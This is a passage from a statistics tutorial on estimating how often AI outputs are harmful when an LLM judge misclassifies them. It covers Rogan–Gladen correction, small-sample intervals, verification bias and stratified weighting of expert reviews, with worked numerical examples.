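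The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with small test sets. For example, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags about 0.6% of harmless responses, so more than half of all samples of 100 harmless responses would contain no false alarms. In those samples, the estimated specificity would be 100% and its estimated variance would be zero.

*Handling misclassification in statistical analysis* (Hársfalvi, 2025) recounts how statisticians dealt with this. Rogan and Gladen's original interval for known sensitivity and specificity performed poorly. An exact method followed in 2010, but it also treated the two rates as known, so its intervals are too narrow when the rates are estimated from small samples. In 2014, Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel combined the Rogan–Gladen formula with an old technique for proportions that adds a few imaginary successes and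 failures to the data before calculating anything.

For a 95% interval, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the harmful examples, and the same to the harmless ones. In the example, sensitivity becomes 73/102 and specificity 98/102.
2. Add about 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged outputs to the log (half of 1.96² each).
3. Compute *h* and its standard error from the adjusted figures. Here *h* becomes 6.1% and the standard error 2.7 points.
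4. Shift the centre by 2 × 1.96² × [*h* × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ − (1 − *h*) × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀], again with the adjusted figures. Here the shift is −0.2 points.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

The resulting interval runs from 0.5% to 11.2%, so the developer's 200 labelled examples are compatible with a harmful rate anywhere from one in 200 to one in nine. The usual interval would have run from 2.6% to 11.9%. Hársfalvi has since developed a likelihood-based interval that tends to be somewhat shorter with about the same coverage.

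Both intervals assume independent observations. If the outputs come in groups, such as turns from the same conversation, a bootstrap that resamples whole groups is safer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, with an estimated sensitivity of 61/70 and specificity of 91/94 based on human labels for 164 pairs. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled 82 papers with all their pairs, drew a new sensitivity and specificity, and applied the formula again.

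### Tests on LLM judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Chungpa Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies the estimator and the Lang–Reiczigel interval to LLM judges. The judge in that paper labels answers as correct or incorrect, so "correct" there corresponds to "harmful" here.

The first simulation used a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, which gives a J of 0.6. The true accuracy was set to 21 values from 0% to 100%. Each value had 10,000 runs, each with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled answers, half of them correct. At all but a few values, the ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every value.

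They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how often each of six models wins, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, they used a random tenth of the votes to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the rest to test the estimate. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model. The intervals were wide, averaging from 18 percentage points for Vicuna-13B to 27 for LLaMA-13B.

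These tests show that the interval works when the assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence of how it performs with an engineer's collection of known examples, because the simulation applied the same error rates to both sets and the Chatbot Arena trials split one pool of votes at random.

Correcting a judge's scores can also make them less reliable when labels are few. Lee and colleagues measured how often raw and corrected scores ranked all six models correctly. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw scores never did, while the corrected scores did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, whose raw scores were already good, the correction cut the success rate from 86% to 46% because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration instead of 10%, the corrected scores were again more successful, at 75% compared with 61% for the raw scores.

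### How to spend the labels

An engineer who can choose how many examples of each kind to collect should not automatically take equal numbers. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the case where sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

They suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind to get rough error rates, then using the rule to divide up the rest. In the running example, 1/*p* − 1 is 11.5 and the square root in the rule is 0.33, so the engineer should collect nearly four harmless examples for every harmful one. With 158 harmless and 42 harmful examples, the standard error falls from 2.4 to 2.0 points without adding examples.

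If experts can label 200 examples, the developer could instead skip the judge, draw 200 outputs at random from the log, and have the experts count the harmful ones. At a harmful rate of 7.2%, that count would have a standard error of 1.8 points, which is smaller than either figure above. The uncertainty about the judge's error rates outweighs the precision gained from its verdicts on 10,000 outputs.

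Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected estimate is better than a plain count of the experts' labels. If the labels come from a large random sample and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate is better only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. If both are below about 85%, the corrected estimate is never better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to help on the comparisons they examined, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

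This is a problem for measuring rare harms, because their true rate is usually near the bottom of those ranges or below them. Even when the judge is good enough, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that the Rogan–Gladen formula makes less precise use of a random sample of labels than prediction-powered inference does. The formula's main advantage is that the labels need not come from the log, so a developer can assemble one set of known examples and use it again next month.

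### When the harmful rate changes

The engineer can reuse the test results without labeling anything new because the formula doesn't use the share of harmful examples in the test set. That share is 50% only because the engineer chose 100 examples of each kind. If the judge flags 15% of next month's outputs, and still flags 72% of harmful outputs and 3% of harmless ones, the new estimate is (15 − 3)/69, or 17.4%.

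Lee and colleagues prove the general result. They let the share of correct answers differ between the labelled set and the test set, but assume that the judge's behaviour given the truth is the same in both, as label-based selection also requires. The law of total probability then holds in the log with the sensitivity and specificity from the labelled set, so solving it gives the log's own rate. (With a finite labelled set, a small bias remains because the formula divides by an estimate.)

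The same change biases methods that carry over other figures from the labelled set. The researchers simulated a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and labelled sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed near 50% throughout, but the alternatives did not. With a labelled set at 25%, for example, their formulas imply that basic prediction-powered inference would give an average estimate of 40%, and that carrying over the chance that an answer is correct given each verdict would give 32%. The chances for the two verdicts correspond to precision and the missed-harm rate, which both depend on how common the harm is.

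*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes this property as robustness to "distribution shift", which a developer could easily read too broadly. The proof covers a change in the proportion of outputs that are harmful, but not a change in what the harmful or harmless outputs are like. If next month's harmless outputs include more medical questions, and the judge tends to flag those, its specificity will fall and the estimate will be too high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in length, style or type of prompt could have this effect. They suggest dividing the outputs into groups, such as short and long responses, measuring the judge's error rates and correcting the flagged rate within each group, and then combining the results.

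### Minus 69 percent

The proof also doesn't cover reviews that depended on the verdict. In the earlier example, verification bias gave the judge an apparent sensitivity of 98.4% and an apparent specificity of 55.1% among the 600 reviewed outputs. Putting those figures into the formula gives

*h* = (0.08 + 0.551 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.551 − 1) = −0.369 / 0.534 ≈ −69%

A harmful rate of minus 69% is impossible. Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula gives a result below 0% or above 100% whenever no true rate could have produced the observed flagged rate with the given sensitivity and specificity. Here, a judge with a specificity of 55.1% could not flag as little as 8% of a log this size. An impossible result is therefore a useful sign that the sensitivity and specificity do not apply to this log.

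The Python code that Lee and colleagues provide can hide the warning because it replaces negative estimates and negative interval endpoints with zero. With the developer's figures, it would return a harmful rate of 0%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 0%, even though experts have already found 244 harmful outputs in the log. A developer should look at the unclipped estimate first.

Milder bias is more dangerous because it produces believable estimates. In the earlier example, the judge has a true sensitivity of 72% and a true specificity of 97%, and 7.2% of outputs in the log are harmful. If reviewers read flagged outputs at twice the rate of unflagged ones, the apparent sensitivity rises to 83.7% and the apparent specificity falls to 94.2%. The formula then gives a harmful rate of 2.8%, which is plausible but less than half the true rate. The estimate turns negative only when reviewers read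 flagged outputs at about 2.8 or more times the rate of unflagged ones.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that the Rogan–Gladen approach needs unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy in the application at hand. The developer could meet this requirement with the Begg–Greenes figures of 72.3% and 96.6%. But the scaling used to calculate those figures already estimates the number of harmful outputs in the log, so the formula would add no information.

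Small negative estimates can also come from ordinary noise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets its corrected rate to zero whenever the judge's positive rate is below 3.2%, the estimated false-alarm rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge's specificity on one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper keeps the raw rates as its main result. A team that tracks a rate from week to week should keep the negative values in its records, because replacing them with zeros makes the long-run average too high.

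The correction is harder when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitors automated customer transactions and raised no flags in one batch. The paper argues that a judged rate of 0% puts no bound on the true rate without independent human labels. Strictly, a trustworthy sensitivity estimate would give a bound, because a judge known to catch 72% of harms would be very unlikely to flag nothing in 10,000 outputs if many were harmful. But the developer can only learn the sensitivity from labels, and the lack of flags may itself mean that the judge can't detect the kind of harm in that batch.

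The same paper also illustrates the more mundane mistake of mixing units. Sensitivity, specificity and the flagged rate must all count the same thing, but the paper's sensitivity of about 20% is the share of failure patterns that the judge caught, while its flagged rate counts conversation turns. The paper therefore presents its corrected figures as only order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Sharing one set of labels across models

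If the judge's error rates don't vary between models, a developer could measure them once, on outputs from an old model, and use them to correct the flagged rate of every new one. This is the formula's main advantage, but developers may be tempted to reuse the rates even when they do vary. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when one model's outputs are harder for the judge to assess than another's.

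Suppose the developer corrects model A's flagged rate with error rates measured on model B. Fiedler shows that, with plenty of labels, the estimate for A is wrong by

[ *h* × (Se for A − Se for B) − (1 − *h*) × (Sp for A − Sp for B) ] / J for B

Here *h* is A's true rate. For rare harms, the specificity term matters most. Suppose the judge has 72% sensitivity and 97% specificity on the old model, and the same sensitivity but 95% specificity on the new one. If both models have a true harmful rate of 7.2%, a developer who uses the old model's figures to correct both flagged rates will estimate 7.2% for the old model and 9.9% for the new one. The new model would appear more than a third worse only because the judge raises more false alarms on it.

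Fiedler tested the problem on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. The shared calibration used labels only for Qwen's answers and applied the resulting error rates to both models. The table shows each judge's J on each model, followed by estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

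| Subject and judge | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |

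In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it was well behind on the raw scores and further behind after the shared correction. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction estimated the difference at −33 points, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19, so a reader would have had no hint that the sign was wrong. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma turned a true accuracy of 77% into an estimate of 24%.

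Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but the resulting estimates were not very informative. For the same judge and subject, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. A J of 0.09 is too close to zero for the formula to work, regardless of who supplies the labels.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, the developer should not share labels between the models. An interval that includes zero does not show that sharing is safe. In maths, both intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear gap between two models that were practically tied.

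When harms are rare, the difference in J can also miss a change in the judge that biases the estimate. Suppose the judge is slightly more likely to flag the new model's outputs, so that its sensitivity rises from 72% to 74% and its specificity falls from 97% to 95%. J stays at 0.69, but the shared correction overstates the new model's harmful rate by 2.9 points. The developer therefore needs to compare the two error rates individually as well as their sum.

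For that comparison to have even a 50% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 97% to 95%, experts would need to label about 740 harmless outputs from each model. If they found the new model's 740 by reading randomly chosen outputs, they would read about 800, and the fraction that were harmful would already estimate the model's harmful rate with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

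## Weighting expert labels when the verdict decided what was reviewed

Suppose the developer checks its records and finds that only the verdict influenced which outputs were reviewed. A script randomly drew 400 of the 800 flagged outputs and 200 of the 9,200 unflagged ones for the experts to review. This is the simplest case of recorded selection. Each set is a fair sample of its group, so the developer can estimate the rate of harmful outputs in each group and average the two rates, weighting them by group size.

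### The stratified estimate

The calculation takes four steps.

1. Estimate precision from the reviewed flagged outputs: 240 out of 400, or 60%.
2. Estimate the missed-harm rate from the reviewed unflagged outputs: 4 out of 200, or 2%.
3. Multiply each figure by the size of its group. That gives 480 harmful outputs among the 800 flagged and 184 among the 9,200 unflagged.
4. Add the two and divide by the size of the log: 664 out of 10,000, or 6.64%.

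In terms of each group's share of the log, the harmful rate is

*h* = 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 6.64%

Statisticians call the groups strata and the result a stratified estimate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend stratified sampling to social media platforms, which must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under that EU law. They point out that a bad classifier can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people decide what counts as a violation and the classifier only sorts the content into groups.

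The flagged rate of 8.0% is too high. The log contains an estimated 320 false alarms and 184 misses, so of the 800 flagged outputs, 480 are harmful, and adding the misses gives 664 harmful outputs, or 6.6% of the log. False alarms outnumbered misses by 40 to 1 among the reviewed outputs, but by less than 2 to 1 in the log.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, for a judge that only answers yes or no, averaging the harmful share for each verdict over the whole log gives the smallest variance achievable with plenty of data, if the labelled outputs are a random sample. The paper also tested this method on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the same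 labels.

The 60% and the 2% apply only to this log, because both depend on how common harm is. In the earlier example, where the judge flags 15% of a month's outputs, they would give a harmful rate of 10.7% instead of 17.4%. Each new log therefore needs fresh reviews of both groups.

### One divided by the review probability

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same number by a different route. Each reviewed output counts as one divided by its chance of review. A flagged output had a chance of 1 in 2, so it counts as 2 outputs, itself and one that nobody read. An unflagged output had a chance of 1 in 46, so it counts as 46. Adding up the weights of the harmful outputs gives

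240 × 2 + 4 × 46 = 480 + 184 = 664

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. It is unbiased because each output's weight is the inverse of its chance of review. A harmful unflagged output has a 1/46 chance of being reviewed and counts as 46 if it is reviewed and 0 if it isn't, so on average it adds 1 to the count of harmful outputs.

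The two methods agree here because the script fixed the number of reviews in each group. They can differ if the script decides at random, separately for each output, whether to send it for review. Suppose it gave every unflagged output a 1 in 46 chance and picked 230 instead of the expected 200, and the experts found 5 of them harmful. With weights of 46, those 230 outputs would represent 10,580, although the log has only 9,200 unflagged outputs, and the estimate would be 5 × 46 = 230 misses. Weighting by the fraction actually reviewed gives each output a weight of 9,200/230 = 40, and the estimate is 5 × 40 = 200 misses. The second estimate is usually better because it corrects for the random variation in how many outputs the script picked.

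Weights are more useful when the chance of review varied within a verdict group, for example with the judge's score. The developer then needs each output's own review probability, because two group averages are no longer enough.

### Recovering sensitivity and specificity

Scaling up the reviews also fills in the four cells of the table for the whole log.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
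| Flagged | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Unflagged | 184 | 9,016 | 9,200 |
| All | 664 | 9,336 | 10,000 |

These counts give the corrected figures from earlier, a sensitivity of 480/664 (72.3%) and a specificity of 9,016/9,336 (96.6%). Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983.

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through a real case in which 2,688 patients had a heart scan for coronary artery disease, but only 471 went on to have angiography, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. Angiography confirmed disease in 195 of the 427 patients who had it after a positive scan and in 5 of the 44 who had it after a negative one. Among those 471 patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. Applying the disease rate found after each scan result to all 1,423 patients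 with positive scans and 1,265 with negative scans changes these figures to 81.9% and 59.2%. It also gives an overall disease rate of about 30%, compared with 42% among patients who had angiography and the 53% of all patients who had a positive scan.

The correction also revealed how little information the study had about missed cases. The standard error of the sensitivity rose from 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points because the corrected figure depends heavily on the 5 diseased patients among the 44.

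Begg and Greenes's variance formula gives the developer a similar warning. For sensitivity it is

Var(Se) ≈ [Se(1 − Se)]² × [ 10,000/(800 × 9,200) + 160/(240 × 400) + 196/(4 × 200) ]

The three terms in the second pair of brackets are 0.0014 from the split between flagged and unflagged outputs, 0.0017 from the reviews of flagged outputs, and 0.245 from the reviews of unflagged outputs. The last term is large because its denominator contains the 4 misses, and it accounts for 99% of the variance. The judge's sensitivity has a standard error of 10 percentage points and a 95% interval of 53% to 92%. Specificity hardly depends on the misses, so its interval is much narrower, from 96.1% to 97.0%.

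Putting the corrected figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula, which returned minus 69% with the uncorrected ones, now gives

*h* = (0.08 + 0.9657 − 1) / (0.7229 + 0.9657 − 1) = 0.0457 / 0.6886 = 6.64%

The agreement is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence for the estimate, because all three inputs come from the same completed table. The developer also shouldn't use the Rogan–Gladen standard error here, because its formula assumes that the flagged rate and the two accuracy figures come from separate data.

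Bhasin and colleagues have turned the Begg–Greenes correction into a free web calculator for people who validate algorithms that search health records. The user enters the counts from the chart review and from the full patient population. The calculator multiplies the precision by the share of patients the algorithm flagged, does the equivalent for the other three cells, and returns the corrected accuracy figures. In the 1,100-patient example described earlier, the correction cuts sensitivity to 62.0% but lowers overall accuracy only from 96.0% to 94.4%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would not see that the algorithm misses more than a third of the cases.

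The calculator is convenient for point estimates but doesn't give confidence intervals, which Bhasin and colleagues list as a possible future feature. Their paper reports an interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected sensitivity. This is far too narrow, because reviewers found only 3 missed cases, and the Begg–Greenes formula gives 36% to 88%. A developer who follows the paper should also calculate the harmful rate separately, because the paper's error about prevalence would turn 6.64% into 8.0%.

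Bhasin and colleagues also warn that the results become hard to interpret if the algorithm fails to classify many patients. Language-model judges sometimes fail in this way, by refusing to answer or returning something unreadable. The developer can treat outputs without a verdict as a third group, with its own random sample of reviews and its own share of the log. With several judges, each combination of verdicts can be a group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies the Begg–Greenes method to three screening tests at once. Three yes-or-no judges would give eight groups.

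### The standard error

The two random samples are independent, so the variance of the estimate is the sum of a part from each group. Each part is the ordinary variance of a proportion, multiplied by the square of the group's share of the log:

Var(*h*) ≈ 0.08² × (0.60 × 0.40)/400 + 0.92² × (0.02 × 0.98)/200

= 0.00000384 + 0.00008295 = 0.00008679

The square root is 0.0093, so the standard error is 0.93 percentage points. The normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 4.8% to 8.5%.

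The unflagged outputs account for 96% of the estimate's variance. If the experts had found one more harmful output, the estimate would have risen by 0.46 points if that output was unflagged, but only 0.02 if it was flagged. Reviewing the other 400 flagged outputs would lower the standard error only to 0.91 points. Two thirds of the reviews went to flagged outputs, which were already well understood, so the estimate is only slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample of 600 outputs, which would have a standard error of 1.02 points. Dividing the reviews differently could make the estimate more precise.

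The formula overstates the error for a closed log because the experts have already read half of the flagged outputs, and those are no longer uncertain. Multiplying each term by the unread share of its group (50% and 97.8%) lowers the standard error to 0.91 points. Wei and colleagues print this factor squared, which would make the error slightly too small. If we are estimating the rate for the process that produced the log, the share of outputs the judge flags is uncertain too, and the standard error is 0.94 points. The choice hardly matters here, but it would if the experts had read most of the log.

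### Four misses

A more serious problem is that the normal interval includes low rates that the data all but rule out and omits higher rates that are quite compatible with the data. For the missed-harm rate alone, the interval runs from 0.06% to 3.9%. At the lower end, the 9,200 unflagged outputs would contain 5 or 6 harmful ones, and the chance that experts would find at least 4 of them by reading 200 outputs is less than one in 100,000. At the upper end, the chance of finding 4 or fewer is about one in ten.

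The Wilson interval mostly fixes this. It also allows 1.96 standard errors either way, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed 2%. The limits are the two values of *p* that solve

(0.02 − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/200

which are 0.8% and 5.0%. The unflagged outputs could therefore contain anywhere from about 70 to about 460 harmful ones.

Small AI evaluations run into the same problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead of the normal interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to test which statistical methods stay reliable in evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics on fewer than 15 items, or on a judge corrected with fewer than 15 human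 labels. A minimum number of labels would not protect the developer here, whose 200 labels on unflagged outputs include only 4 positives.

Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by redrawing the sample many times. Goldstein and colleagues, writing about health records, consider the bootstrap a sensible default for estimates of precision and the missed-harm rate, but suggest other methods when data are sparse. Arawjo's caution suits this problem better. The number of misses varies somewhat between redraws if the original 200 labels include 4 misses, but if they include none, every redrawn sample will also have none.

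Goldstein and colleagues also describe a simulation that handles this better when there are at least a few misses. It draws a plausible precision and missed-harm rate on the log-odds scale, uses them to assign a simulated label to every unreviewed case, counts the positives, and repeats this many times. On that scale, the developer's interval for the missed-harm rate is 0.8% to 5.2%, very close to the Wilson interval.

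The developer still needs an interval for the whole log. Applying the Wilson formula directly to the 6.64% would be a mistake, because, as *Geostatistical analysis and mapping of malaria risk in children of Mozambique* notes, the formula does not allow for unequal weights. A simple alternative is to find a Wilson interval for each group and combine the distances from the estimates to the limits:

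- For flagged outputs, the upper limit is 64.7%, which is 4.7 points above the estimate. Multiplied by 0.08, that is 0.37 points of the harmful rate.
- For unflagged outputs, the upper limit is 5.0%, which is 3.0 points above the estimate. Multiplied by 0.92, that is 2.79 points.
- The square root of 0.37² + 2.79² is 2.81, so the upper limit for the log is 6.64 + 2.81, or 9.5%.

The same calculation with the lower limits gives 5.5%. The interval, 5.5% to 9.5%, is a little wider than the normal one and reaches more than twice as far above the estimate as below it. A developer who has promised to stay below 9% could have taken reassurance from the normal interval but not from this one.

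A few expert labels can change the developer's estimates a lot, whichever interval is used. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a similar example, in which 500 patients are screened for cancer and doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 who had normal scans. If 5 of the 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity of the scan is 57%. It is 77% if 2 have cancer, 87% if 1 does and 100% if none do.

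| Misses found in 200 | Harmful rate | Judge's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 91% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 84% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 72% |
| 6 | 7.6% | 63% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 57% |

If the true missed-harm rate were 2%, samples of 200 would regularly contain 2 misses or 6. Two teams auditing the same log with the same design could therefore report sensitivities of 84% and 63% without either making an error. The estimated harmful rate is more stable than the sensitivity because it includes the 480 harmful outputs among the flagged ones, however many misses the sample contains. If the judge caught less of the harm, the estimate would depend more on the misses.

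### No misses

Suppose the experts had found nothing harmful among the 200 unflagged outputs. The estimated missed-harm rate would be 0%, with a normal interval from 0% to 0%, which is plainly wrong. As an upper bound, the developer can use the rate at which a sample with no harmful outputs would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If a share *p* of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance that 200 random ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* = 1.49%.

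The shortcut, known as the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of reviews. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the experts reviewed 200 unflagged outputs and found none harmful, the developer could say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/200, or 1.5%, of unflagged outputs are harmful. That is still up to 138 harmful outputs, so if the flagged outputs contain another 480, the overall harmful rate could be as high as 6.2%. To lower the bound on the missed-harm rate to 0.1%, the experts would have to review 3,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful.

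Published studies have treated a sample with no missed cases as proof of a perfect test. The same paper on verification bias re-examined a study in which researchers tested 435 women for human papillomavirus, using swabs the women took themselves, and gave 122 of them the definitive examination. The researchers reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% without a confidence interval. None of the examined women with a negative swab was found to be ill, but a single such case would have cut the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

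Magesh, Rothbacher and colleagues (2025) handled very rare misses more carefully in *A Comprehensive Dataset of Factory Farms in California Compiled Using Computer Vision*. They used an image model to search nearly half a million satellite tiles for farms. People checked all 20,599 tiles that had a confident detection, contained the location of a known permit, or lay next to a confirmed farm. They then checked a stratified random sample of 26,925 of the remaining tiles and found almost no farms.

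The team estimated that its list of 2,121 farms was 98% complete, with a 95% interval from 82% to 98%. Most of the uncertainty came from tiles in which the model had detected nothing. The team estimated that about 0.01% of these tiles showed a farm, with an upper limit of 0.13%, and 393,355 of them remained unchecked. At the upper limit, the team would have missed more than 500 tiles with farms, compared with the roughly 3,000 it had found. Because many strata had no positives, the team combined exact binomial limits from each stratum instead of using limits based on the normal distribution.

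### Reviewing only what the judge flagged

Many teams never check the cases their classifier did not flag. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* found 19 studies that validated algorithms for French health databases. Seventeen reported precision, but only nine reported how often unflagged patients did not have the disease.

If the developer's experts had reviewed only the 400 flagged outputs, the precision of 60% would give a lower bound of about 4.8% on the harmful rate, or 4.4% after allowing for sampling error (the Wilson interval for the precision is 55% to 65%). Their labels would not give a useful upper bound or an estimate of sensitivity.

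The floor equals the true harmful rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, so a judge that catches a third of harmful outputs produces a floor at a third of the true rate. Wei and colleagues show this with a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news-site comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, about 58% of which were toxic. A team that checked only the removed comments would have found about 33,000 toxic ones, giving a floor of 1.9% when the true rate was 5.9%. The filter's overall accuracy was still nearly 95%, because most comments were harmless and it did not remove them.

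The floor is also a poor measure of change over time. If an update raised the judge's sensitivity from 72% to 90%, the floor would rise from 4.8% to 6.0% even though the model's outputs were no more harmful. Wei and colleagues make the same criticism of platforms that publish the number of posts they remove, since a rise could reflect more hate speech, stricter moderation or a new policy.

Dividing the 4.8% floor by a trustworthy sensitivity from another source would turn it into an estimate. In the earlier test on known examples, the judge flagged 72 of 100 harmful outputs, which gives 4.8% / 0.72 = 6.7%. The standard error is about half a percentage point, compared with 2.4 points for the Rogan–Gladen estimate, because the experts' reviews replace the noisy specificity figure. But this estimate assumes that the harm in the log is as hard to catch as the known examples. If the judge catches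 only half of the harm in the log, the true rate is 9.6%, and experts who review only flagged outputs would never discover this.

When flags are rare, the developer would learn more about the harmful rate by reviewing only the unflagged outputs. The developer would estimate 184 misses but not know how many of the 800 flagged outputs were harmful, so the harmful rate would lie between 1.8% and 9.8%, before allowing for sampling error. Wei and colleagues had this problem when they studied personal attacks on six Reddit forums. They could sample the comments still visible but had incomplete records of those moderators had removed. They assumed that every removed comment was an attack, which gave them an upper limit on the share of attacks that moderators caught. On the politics forum, where they estimated that 7% of visible comments were attacks, that limit was only about 10%.

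## Using judge scores and other records to sharpen the estimate

The 6.64% estimate is right only if the choice of outputs for expert review depended only on the judge's verdict. Many judges also return a score, and a team that checks unflagged outputs will often prefer those the judge almost flagged. If the developer's script favored those outputs, the 200 unflagged outputs are not a fair sample of the 9,200, and the calculation has to include the score.

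### Splitting the unflagged outputs by score

Suppose the log shows that the script split the unflagged outputs into 1,200 with scores near the threshold and 8,000 with low scores, then sampled at random from each group.

| | Outputs | Reviewed | Harmful | Review probability | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 400 | 240 | 1 in 2 | 480 |
| Unflagged, near threshold | 1,200 | 150 | 4 | 1 in 8 | 32 |
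| Unflagged, low score | 8,000 | 50 | 0 | 1 in 160 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 244 | | 512 |

Near-threshold outputs make up 13% of all unflagged outputs but 75% of the unflagged outputs that experts read, and all four misses were near-threshold. The earlier calculation applied the 2% miss rate among the outputs experts read to all 9,200 unflagged outputs, which gave an estimate of 184 misses. Estimating misses separately for near-threshold outputs and the rest gives 32. The estimated harmful rate falls to 512 out of 10,000, or 5.12%, and the judge's estimated sensitivity rises from 72% to 94%.

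As in the earlier example about medical outputs, the analysis has to include every recorded feature that influenced review and is related to harm. Features that predict harm but did not influence review can be left out without causing bias, though including them can make the estimate more precise.

The lower estimate is also less certain, because only 50 reviews represent 8,000 low-scoring outputs. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of that group could be harmful, which would add 480 harmful outputs and bring the rate to 9.9%. A single harmful output among the 50 would have counted as 160 and raised the estimate to 6.72%.

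The usual standard error does not reflect this. A group with no observed harm adds no variance to the formula, so the standard error comes out at 0.25 percentage points, about a quarter of the earlier figure. Combining Wilson intervals for the three groups, as before, gives a more realistic range of 4.7% to 10.9%, which is wider than the 5.5% to 9.5% from the analysis that ignored the score.

### Adding weighted residuals to predictions

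Three groups are easy to handle, but if review also depended on topic, language and length, the developer would have hundreds, many with no reviews. A statistical model can instead predict the chance of harm from the records, and the expert labels can correct the model's errors. Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting.

1. Predict the chance of harm for every output, reviewed or not, using only the records.
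2. Add up the predictions.
3. For each reviewed output, subtract the prediction from the expert label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Divide this residual by the output's review probability.
4. Add the weighted residuals to the sum of the predictions, and divide by the number of outputs in the log.

With *m* for an output's prediction, *y* for its expert label, π for its review probability and *N* for the size of the log, the estimator is

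*h* = [ Σ *m* + Σ (*y* − *m*)/π ] / *N*

where the first sum covers all outputs and the second covers only the reviewed ones.

The judge's verdict can serve as a crude prediction, with 1 for flagged and 0 for unflagged.

| | Sum of predictions | Sum of residuals | Weight | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | −160 | 2 | −320 | 480 |
| Near threshold | 0 | +4 | 8 | +32 | 32 |
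| Low score | 0 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 800 | | | −288 | 512 |

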